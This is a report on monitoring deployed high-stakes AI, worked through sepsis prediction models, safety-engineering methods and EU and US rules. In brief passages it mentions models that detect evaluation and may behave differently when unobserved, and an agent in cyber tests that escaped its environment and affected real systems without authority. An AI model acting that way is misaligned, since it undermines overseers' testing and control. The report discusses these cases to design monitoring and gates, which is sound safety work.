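# Monitoring high-stakes AI systems after deployment: detection, human escalation and what safety engineering can teach

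## Why a tested system still has to be watched

Hospitals, carmakers, police forces and software companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in work where an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or large and irreversible damage. Such systems are high-stakes. The organisation that builds a system (the developer) tests it before release, and the organisation that puts it to use (the deployer) sometimes tests it again. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring the system, the people who use it and its effects once it is in real operation, which includes a pilot on a single hospital ward.

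A test before release shows how a system performed on certain cases, under certain conditions, on a certain date. Safety in use also depends on the patients, roads or users involved later, and on what people do with the output. Sepsis prediction illustrates the difference. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. Hundreds of US hospitals run software that tries to predict it, and several research groups have compared the software's predictions with what happened to the patients.

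### Four numbers from an invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital group uses a model to score 500 patients a day for sepsis risk, and 20 of them develop sepsis. The model flags 16 of those 20, along with 48 patients who never develop it. These starting numbers stay fixed from here on.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 432 | 436 |
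| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients whom the model flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag (432 of 480, or 90%). Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct (16 of 64, or 25%). The base rate is the share of all scored patients who have sepsis (20 of 500, or 4%).

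Even with a specificity of 90%, the model produces 48 false alerts a day in this group, three for every correct one, because there are 24 patients without sepsis for each patient with it. At a hospital where the base rate is 2%, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of 10 septic patients and 49 of the other 490. Its precision drops from 25% to 14% because sepsis is less common there.

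Each of these ratios needs exposure as its denominator. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could occur, counted in cases, miles or task-hours. Missing four patients a day is a fair result out of 20 but a dreadful one out of five.

The table also depends on knowing who really had sepsis. This ground truth often comes late or never, and it varies with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model over 198,494 patient encounters in a Massachusetts health system without showing clinicians its scores. They compared three established definitions of sepsis. The base rate was 2.9% under the definition common in research, 2.0% under the one for public-health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one used for hospital quality reporting.

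The model's accuracy also varied with the definition of sepsis. The usual summary measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 for the three definitions, in the same order as before. A deployer who changed definitions mid-year would see the measured accuracy jump even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

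### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, about 7%. At the cut-off Michigan used, the model raised an alert on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision was 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

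Epic and the Michigan team may both have reported their figures honestly. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained why the figures differ in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

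Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's reply that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do first, and that Michigan's cut-off was a low one, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. The point about tuning is fair, but the one about the cut-off helps less, because a higher cut-off reduces false alarms by missing more patients, and this model already missed two-thirds of them. The AUROC also does not depend on the cut-off.

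In 2022 Epic released a second version, a different kind of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60% of septic patients, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model at the same sensitivity. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still for patients who do not have sepsis.

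The new model gives no reliable score in the first hour if a basic blood count is missing, and the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who became septic in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the septic encounters. Counting those encounters as missed, as they were in practice, lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

How alerts are counted matters as much, because the same model can have very different precision figures that are all correct. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Precision, the share of alerts that were right, was between 13% and 26% when judged once per hospital stay, but between 2% and 4% when each score was judged on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

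Outside researchers have continued to study Epic's tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a meta-analysis that put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, though Epic pointed out that most of the underlying studies tested first-generation models. Researchers also tested Epic's separate model for children on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities, where it caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases with a precision of 3%, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Epic answered that the study measured its tool against different criteria for sepsis, which is another instance of the ground-truth problem. The article also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of the children the tool did not flag had no sepsis, but with only 189 cases in that many visits, a model that never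 flagged anyone would have scored 99.9%.

### What a test before release cannot settle

The Epic case involves a fairly simple statistical model. With newer systems, the gap between test and use has more causes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the fact that developers mostly evaluate their systems in controlled settings. Such settings hold constant things that vary in use. Among the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study, for example, the cut-off score needed to catch 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital in Michigan's position that used Emory's cut-off would have missed many more patients, even though the model had passed its tests in both places. Some AI models can also detect that they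 are being evaluated, so they may behave differently when nobody is testing them.

Testing is also harder when a system's output varies. The first Epic model returns the same score whenever it gets the same inputs. A generative system, which writes text or code, may answer the same request differently each time, so one test run is only a sample of what it may do. Suppose a software agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something destructive in each task, independently of the others. A test of 300 tasks then has a 74% chance of showing no failures, but at 10,000 tasks a month the agent will average ten failures a month. Even careful testing can miss such a failure because the agent handles far more tasks in use than in testing.

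A model's inputs can also change after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that can affect a medical model, including changes in the mix of patients, the way staff capture data, local information systems, the design of the work, clinicians' habits and standards of care. How fast this happens has to be measured, using statistics to tell a real shift from weekly noise, and it need not be fast. Dutta's team computed their model's accuracy week by week from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. That is some reassurance about a frozen model in one health system over half a year, but it is little evidence of how a model would perform in a hospital that changes its laboratory or opens a new ward.

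Users also change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and one participant in the NIST workshops asked how to document this "interpretive drift". A nurse who has to check eight patients to find one case, as Singh estimated for the first Epic model, may start to check less carefully. Another may start to assume that a patient is fine if there is no alert. Adaptation can also distort the measurement. In the 2026 study, the label "sepsis" depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to be labelled as having sepsis, and the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they find it partly reassuring that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live. A silent trial like the Massachusetts one avoids the problem because clinicians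 don't see the alerts, but this also means it can't show how they would respond to them.

### How mature the practice is

Most specialists agree that deployed systems need monitoring, but they have far less to offer on how to do it. To identify the difficulties, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

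| Category | What it measures | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system goes on working as intended | Sensitivity and precision over time |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Scores that arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | What nurses do after an alert |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Who can alter the inputs or the cut-off |
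| Compliance | Fit with laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the records satisfy a regulator |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Whether care improves across the region |

Rao's team describe the field's best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they lacked trustworthy ground truth, agreed baselines and any standard to monitor against. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published papers, while security took up a smaller share. The team think this could mean that researchers have neglected the human side.

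The NIST report surveys problems without testing any monitoring method, and the participants in its monitoring workshop presumably think monitoring matters. Still, a separate literature search supports the report's concerns. El Arab's group searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development that met their criteria. Only some of those followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries.

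From here on, this report focuses mainly on functionality, human factors and security. Functionality and human factors determine whether the model keeps catching 16 in 20 septic patients and whether anyone responds when it does. Security matters most for software agents, and Rao's team include under it the problem of systems that behave differently when observed. The report also covers operational faults when they damage accuracy, which they easily can.

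### The monitoring loop

Monitoring needs six steps to protect people: record, detect, judge, escalate, act and learn. Staff record each score, the data behind it, the response and, later, the outcome. They detect departures from what they expected. Someone judges whether a departure is real and how serious it is, then escalates it to a person with more authority, time or knowledge to act on it. That person acts, perhaps by changing the cut-off or switching the model off. Afterwards the organisation learns from the failure by removing the cause, adding the failure to its tests and warning others. The organisation uses hazard analysis to decide in advance which failures to look for.

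Suppose the invented group replaces its laboratory software one weekend. Results for lactate, a blood measure that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, now arrive under a code that the model does not recognise. The model keeps producing scores because it accepts missing values, as the one in the Massachusetts trial did. In this example, it now flags 10 of the 20 septic patients each day instead of 16, and 40 other patients instead of 48. Alerts fall from 64 a day to 50, and precision falls from 25% to 20%. The model now misses 10 septic patients a day instead of 4, but the nurses may notice only that they get fewer alerts.

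Monitoring can fail at several points, and each of these failures leaves patients no better off than if nobody had been watching. If the group stores the scores but not the inputs, its analysts see fewer alerts but cannot tell a broken data feed from a healthier week. If it stores everything but charts only precision, the slip looks like noise, and the misses go unnoticed until the discharge diagnoses come in. An analyst may notice the drop in alerts at once but attribute it to the season. Or she may identify the problem correctly but report it to a committee that meets once a month. At six extra misses a day, a 30-day wait means 180 patients get no warning. Even if her message reaches the chief physician within the hour, he may have no authority to stop the model and no nurse-led screening to put in its place.

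The later steps seem to be neglected. One workshop participant told NIST it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". El Arab's group concluded that monitoring leads to action more readily when hospitals link it to a set procedure for correcting faults, though they present this as their interpretation of limited research, not a validated standard.

Learning is the slowest step. If the invented group repairs the lactate code and tells nobody, the next hospital to replace its laboratory software will lose its warnings in the same way. The Michigan results on the real Epic model have been public since June 2021, and the better version has been available since 2022. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

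## From hazards to a monitoring plan

When a hospital buys a sepsis model, the software logs its own uptime, the number of alerts and the time each score took, but it cannot log the patients the model misses. A monitoring plan that starts from the available data therefore tends to leave those patients out. The lactate fault in the invented hospital would barely show on a dashboard built this way, because the scores would still arrive on time.

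Safety engineers work in the other direction. They start with the harm and identify the hazard, the state of the system that could lead to it. Then they list the barriers that stop the hazard from causing harm, such as a nurse's check or a rollback. Finally, they choose indicators, the measurements that track the hazard. If the data for an indicator don't exist, the plan has to include collecting them. NIST's six categories of monitoring help find gaps in a finished plan, but they don't show which of a hundred possible measurements matters on a given ward.

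### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and makers of cars and medical devices now use it routinely. A team lists every component or process step and asks how each one could fail. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the likely cause and the existing means of detecting it. In the classic version, the team then scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. The team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first and rescores them after the repair.

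In the lactate example, the component is the laboratory feed, the failure mode is an unknown code, the cause is new software and the effect is six extra missed patients a day. A team might give this 9 for severity, 2 for frequency (laboratories seldom change their software) and 9 for detection, because nothing in the hospital would raise an alarm. Alerts that take a few seconds to load might get 3, 8 and 7. The products are 162 for the unknown code and 168 for the slow alerts, so the team would fix the slow alerts before the fault that causes missed patients.

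But the scores are only rankings. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but it isn't defined as three times as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning. In 2019 a joint handbook of the US and German car industries replaced that number with tables that give severity the most weight. For monitoring, the detection score is the most useful of the three on its own, because a severe failure that nobody would notice is a strong candidate for an indicator.

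Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapted the method to AI in September 2026. They sort failures into four levels:

1. A technical component fails, for example through a wrong prediction, drift in the inputs or a broken data format.
2. The operational loop fails. The system picks the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, retries without end or escalates too late, even if each single output looks plausible.
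3. The system's conduct breaks a rule about authority, honesty, privacy, safety or oversight.
4. The network or its governance fails, for instance when several agents share one blind spot or lose facts as they pass work along.

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cyber evaluations in which an agent found a way out to the network (level 1), kept acting outside its test environment (level 2) and affected real systems without authority (level 3), while the people running the test did not oversee it closely enough (level 4).

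Their failure table has twelve rows. These four give an idea of it, with the technical terms put into plainer words.

| Failure | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | Shifts in the inputs; errors on known test cases | Drift monitoring, targeted re-evaluation, cautious routing of cases |
| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Spikes in tool errors, longer runs | Health checks, automatic cut-offs |
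| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Vague procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target | Action outside the task's scope, attempted destructive command | Least privilege, independent gate, confirmation, rollback |
| Loss of information between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Structured handoffs with the source text attached |

The table is useful for a team that would otherwise think only of wrong predictions. It is not yet a monitoring plan, because it has no columns for severity, exposure, limits or the person who must act. The team also needs to check the signals against its own system. The second row lists a spike in tool errors as the sign of a changed interface, but the hypothetical sepsis model accepts missing values, so the changed lactate code produces no error. The hospital would have to count missing results instead.

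### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is done wrong, though no single component appears to have failed. An analysis of each part separately can easily miss such accidents.

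Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. She treats safety as a control problem, in which people, software and organisations issue commands, receive feedback and sometimes act on a false picture of the situation. The analysis has four steps.

The team first names the losses it will not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. For the invented hospital, the main loss is death or lasting organ damage from sepsis that doctors treat too late. The hazard is that a patient on the ward has sepsis and no clinician has recognised it. This hazard exists with or without the model, which is only one of the barriers against it.

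Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The model alerts the nurse, the nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, and the doctor orders treatment. Vital signs and laboratory results pass back up the structure. At a higher level, a hospital committee sets the cut-off, the IT department changes the data feeds and the developer issues updates.

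In the third step the team takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson distinguishes four ways.

| How the action is unsafe | The model raises an alert | The nurse examines the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No alert for a septic patient whose lactate result is missing | No examination, because no alert came |
| Harmful when given | False alerts draw nurses away from other beds | A sicker patient waits during a false alarm |
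| Wrong time or order | The alert comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics | The examination comes hours after the alert |
| Too short or too long | The alert disappears when the score dips for one reading | The nurse checks once and does not return |

Reversing each entry gives a constraint. The first row, for example, gives the constraint that nurses must examine every patient with signs of infection at set intervals, whether or not the model has raised an alert.

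The last step is to work out why someone would break a constraint. A nurse may skip an examination because she believes that no alert means no sepsis. She believes this partly because her screen shows a score but not that the lactate result was missing. Higher up in the organization, the IT department replaces the laboratory software without telling anyone responsible for the model, because no procedure connects the two. Both problems suggest something to measure, even though no component has broken.

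FMEA works better when the parts are known, their faults are fairly independent and the team needs a ranking. It suits a data pipeline, a sensor or a pager system. STPA works better when people share control with software, when the software has some discretion, or when the design is still open. It produces no probabilities, and a large system can yield hundreds of unsafe actions that someone then has to rank by other means. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas claim that STPA found everything the traditional methods found in comparative evaluations, and more. They are advocates of the method, and finding more scenarios doesn't prove that STPA prevents more accidents. A hospital with little time could sensibly start with a short STPA to find the hazards and the people who can act on them, then apply FMEA to the few components that the barriers need most.

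### From assumptions to indicators

Both analyses give the hospital a list of assumptions that must stay true for the system to be safe. In a 2015 paper on leading indicators, Leveson proposed monitoring assumptions of this kind. She uses "indicator" to mean a warning that an assumption has broken or is weakening. She pairs each indicator with actions that keep the assumption true, actions that limit the damage if it fails, and "signposts", foreseeable events that should prompt a reassessment.

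One assumption is that lactate results reach the model. Requiring the model's owner to approve laboratory changes helps keep this true, and regular nurse-led screening limits the damage if it fails. Replacing the laboratory software is a signpost, and the share of results that reach the model is the indicator. This approach depends on people writing their assumptions down, so it does little about those nobody thought of.

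Makers of automated vehicles have a stricter version. Under UL 4600, a standard Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to one claim in that argument. Suppose a developer claims its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist at most once in a million kilometres. If the fleet does so three times in the next million, the developer has strong reason to doubt the claim, even though nobody was hurt. It must then fix the car or revise the argument. Averages such as passenger comfort or journey time may also be worth tracking, but no safety claim depends on them.

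This also gives a way to set limits. If a hospital accepted a model because it catches at least 70% of septic patients, the limit is 70%. A hospital that bought the model without any stated claim has to write one before it can set a limit this way.

Engineers call an indicator leading if it changes before harm occurs and lagging if it counts harm already done. The process industries learned the danger of relying on the wrong mix from a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls had become rarer, but that was little evidence about the risk of an explosion. After the US Chemical Safety Board called for better indicators, the American Petroleum Institute (API) published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, which sorts indicators into four tiers.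 The hospital column below is an analogy and not part of the API document.

| Tier | In a refinery | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release of hazardous material with major consequences | Death or organ damage after a missed sepsis case |
| 2 | Release with lesser consequences | Late treatment without lasting harm |
| 3 | Demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | A nurse finds, in time, a septic patient whom the model missed |
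| 4 | Weakness in routine discipline, such as overdue inspections | Overdue checks of the laboratory feed |

The first two tiers are mostly lagging indicators and suit comparisons between companies, for which API uses events per 200,000 hours worked. The lower tiers are more leading and more specific to each site. They also supply more data, because a well-run plant may go years without a tier 1 event. However, staff can easily improve a tier 4 figure without improving safety. They can tick off every inspection of a feed without checking whether the results arrive, so the hospital needs some indicators that measure the barrier itself.

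### Two finished entries

A usable plan entry names the hazard, the indicator, the exposure, the limit, the owner and the action to take when the limit is reached. For missed sepsis, the hypothetical hospital needs a fast indicator and a slow one.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient has sepsis and no clinician has recognised it | The same |
| Indicator | Share of lactate results that reach the model | Septic patients whom the model did not flag |
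| Exposure | All lactate results that the laboratory issues | All patients with confirmed sepsis, about 140 a week |
| Limit | Below 95% in any six hours | More than 42 in a week |
| Owner | Clinical IT lead on duty | Physician in charge of patient safety |
| Action at the limit | Warn the wards, start extra nurse-led screening, repair the feed | Review every miss; suspend the model if the cause remains unknown |

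The slow limit is 42 missed patients a week, because the model is claimed to catch at least 70% of septic patients and 30% of the weekly 140 is 42. At its usual sensitivity of 80%, the model misses 28 in an average week, so ordinary variation will seldom push the count above the limit. After the lactate fault, it misses 70. This indicator's weakness is that confirmed diagnoses may arrive weeks later. The entry must also specify the definition of sepsis, given how much the choice of definition changed the results in the Massachusetts study.

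The fast indicator's 95% limit is a judgement that allows for the occasional missing result. When the code changes, the share drops to zero, so the indicator crosses its limit within six hours. By then, at six extra misses a day, one or two more patients have gone without a warning. The fast indicator covers only this cause, however. If the patients change and the feed stays intact, only the slow indicator will react.

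For the second hazard, suppose the hospital group uses a software agent to maintain the links between its computer systems, and the agent carries out 10,000 tasks a month. It is allowed to rewrite code tables in a test copy, but only an engineer may approve a change to the live system. The loss to prevent is the same as before, because a wrong change to the laboratory codes would again leave septic patients without a warning.

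Instructions to the agent are not a sufficient barrier. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including permitted tools, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping, while restricting its access like that of an untrusted account. Permissions and an independent gate must enforce the rules. The gate must check each action before it happens, and the agent must not be able to switch it off.

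| | Attempts | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent is in a position to change a live clinical system without approval | The same |
| Indicator | Unapproved changes that the gate blocks | Live changes with no matching approval |
| Exposure | Tasks completed, about 10,000 a month | All changes in the live system's own log |
| Limit | More than 20 per 10,000 tasks | One |
| Owner | Engineer who runs the agent | Head of IT security |
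| Action at the limit | Pause the agent and review its instructions and permissions | Isolate the agent, withdraw its credentials, restore the last approved version |

At the earlier rate of one failure in 1,000 tasks, the gate will block about ten forbidden changes a month. The limit of 20 allows for random variation. A drop to zero could mean that the agent has improved or that the gate has stopped working. The security team can tell which by sending a harmless forbidden request through the gate every week and checking that the gate blocks it. The breach indicator also needs separate evidence, so it uses the live system's log instead of the agent's account of what it did.

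The two limits differ so much because averages hide rare disasters. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity:

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Average repair time does not measure how serious a violation is. Ten violations a month that each take an hour to repair average ten hours a month, and so does one violation every ten months that takes a hundred hours. The hospital cannot treat the two cases alike if the rarer violation disables the sepsis warnings. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. They recommend responses that grow with severity, starting with extra logging, then pausing and human confirmation, and finally blocking and isolation.

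A plan also needs a rule for when to review its entries, because evidence about a system holds only for the version it came from. When the developer changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a permission, the owner of each entry should check whether its assumption and limit still make sense.

### What the law asks for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the "provider" (roughly, the developer) of any system the Act classes as high-risk to have a monitoring plan. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, some of it from deployers, and use it to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation.

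The original Act also required the European Commission to set a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power. Providers still need a plan (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), but the Commission will only publish guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the central rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Khan and Saeed's *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) places software that ranks emergency calls in the first group and many AI medical devices in the second.

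It is less clear whether Article 72 was postponed along with those rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the high-risk obligations as a whole as postponed, while Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. They differ because the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is in a later chapter, where the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies.

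The tracker's reading matches the text of the law, but it probably has little practical effect. The postponed sections include both the rule that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Until those apply, it is unclear what a provider would check its system against. A cautious provider would still write the plan early, since a year of baseline data is useful.

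The gap is larger for systems already on the market. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A sepsis model that stays the same while the hospitals around it change could therefore remain outside Article 72 for years, even though monitoring matters a great deal in that case. European device law fills part of the gap because it already requires manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance. Khan and Saeed note that manufacturers can build the AI controls into their existing quality systems, but warn that a company supplying the underlying general-purpose model may alter it without any action by the hospital.

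The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed more detail, but less of it is binding. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers AI in medical devices over their whole life. Yoo and Bailey (2025), in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, summarise what the draft says a monitoring plan should contain: methods for finding and assessing changes in performance, a search for their causes (such as shifts in the input data or patient mix), and a procedure for updates and corrections. A manufacturer could cite a sound plan as a risk control when applying to sell the device. In July 2026 the guidance was still marked as a draft, "not for implementation". According to MedTech Dive, the head of the agency's device centre has said that it plans a final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize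 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

In the meantime, FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which closed on 1 December 2025, sought advice on metrics, data sources and the balance between human review and automated monitoring. It also asked what should trigger a closer look and how to define and respond to a decline in performance, which are the hardest parts of a plan entry. The FDA stressed that the document was neither draft nor final guidance.

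Manufacturers largely replied that they need no new framework. According to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the trade association AdvaMed argues for using the quality systems companies already run. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists existing duties to measure feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and improve them through surveillance. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, says manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

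They have a point about duplication, since a quality system already has procedures for investigating and correcting faults, and a second set of paperwork would not catch more sepsis. But complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of failure. In the lactate example, the nurses get fewer alerts, which most of them would welcome, so nobody complains. The confirmed diagnoses are also in the hospital's records, which the manufacturer's quality system may not cover. Existing rules could accommodate good monitoring, but a manufacturer could also meet general duties like these without ever measuring missed cases.

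The American Hospital Association, which represents deployers, asked the FDA for more specific rules on one point, the reporting of harm. It said the reporting form has categories such as malfunction, injury and death, but none for risks particular to AI. It also said the agency has approved more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices.

The FDA addressed monitoring again in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and again set no policy. Manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more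 on monitoring afterwards. If it does, patients will depend on the monitoring plan for some of the protection they now get from testing before sale.

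## Collecting evidence and detecting change

The slow entry in the hypothetical hospital's plan requires a weekly count of septic patients the model did not flag. To get that count, the hospital must record the model's output for every patient and find out later who had sepsis. It must also decide how large a rise in misses is too large to attribute to chance.

### What to record

A good log lets an analyst work out, months later, what the system received, what it produced and how people responded. The first thing to record is the version of the model and of the components around it. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out that preprocessing code, thresholds, data interfaces and software dependencies can alter what the user sees. It recommends locking the model version for every clinical release and recording the data snapshot and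 dependencies behind it.

The hospital should store the inputs twice, once as the laboratory sent them and once as they reached the model. After the lactate fault, the laboratory's copy shows the unknown code, while the model's copy shows only a missing value, which could also mean that no doctor ordered the test. The log must also cover the 436 patients a day who trigger no alert, because all the misses are among them.

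An agent needs a longer log than a predictive model because it also takes actions. Pan and colleagues ask for a trajectory log, which records each step of a task from start to finish, along with the configuration in use at the time. The table compares their list with an equivalent for the sepsis model.

| | Sepsis model | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, cut-off, code mappings, dependencies | Model, instructions, available tools |
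| Inputs | Each value as sent and as received, with times | Task, information retrieved, memory read or changed |
| Actions | Score, alert, time the alert reached the ward | Tool calls, handoffs to other agents, outside effects |
| Permissions | Changes to the cut-off, and who made them | Each permission check and its result |
| People | Examinations, overrides, orders | Approvals, refusals, interruptions |
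| Outcome | Diagnosis, definition used, date it arrived | Severity of any failure, repair, recovery |
| Exposure | All patients scored | All tasks, including uneventful ones |

These records usually sit in several systems. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of fragmented logs, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of every agent at the same instant. A shared case number and synchronised clocks at least make it easier to work out the order of events afterwards.

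More detailed logs also reduce privacy. Rao and colleagues note that even if an agent's identifier contains no personal information, someone could still trace the user from the timestamps and activities in an incident report. Logs may hold personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Pan and colleagues accept that a deployer may protect sensitive content, as long as enough of the record remains to reconstruct the event.

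One compromise is to keep the full records on site and send out only totals. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tried this with chest X-ray software at two UK National Health Service (NHS) trusts (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). Patient data stayed inside each trust, but the platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data too late and lost two of the three kinds of results they wanted from it. If a hospital had the same rule and its sepsis diagnoses took six weeks to arrive, it would delete every input to its sepsis score before learning whether the score was right.

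### Late outcomes and unchecked cases

The most direct way to monitor a system is to compare its outputs with the truth. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* calls this method ideal but impractical, because staff might have to follow patients for years and order tests that the patients don't need for their care.

Even a delay of weeks in getting the true labels is a problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) modelled a classifier that handles 300 cases a day, with an alarm set to go off when precision dropped by more than 5%. When the labels came a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of 1.7 days each. When they came a month late, it never went off, largely because the simulation lasted only about 33 days and left little time for the labels to arrive. Any hospital that waits for discharge diagnoses faces the same delay, because its alarm can't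 respond to a drop in precision until the labels arrive.

Some outcomes never arrive because nobody looks for them. The plan's slow indicator assumes that someone eventually diagnoses every septic patient. If doctors order blood cultures mainly for patients with an alert, they may put a missed patient's decline down to something else. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. In the extreme case, doctors check flagged patients only, so the records show 16 septic patients a day, all of them flagged, and a sensitivity of 100%. If the true sensitivity falls to 65%, the records show 13 out of 13, which is still 100%. Precision does slip from 25% to 21%, but a quiet spell for sepsis would have the same effect. (Alerts can also change which diagnoses doctors record, which is a separate problem.)

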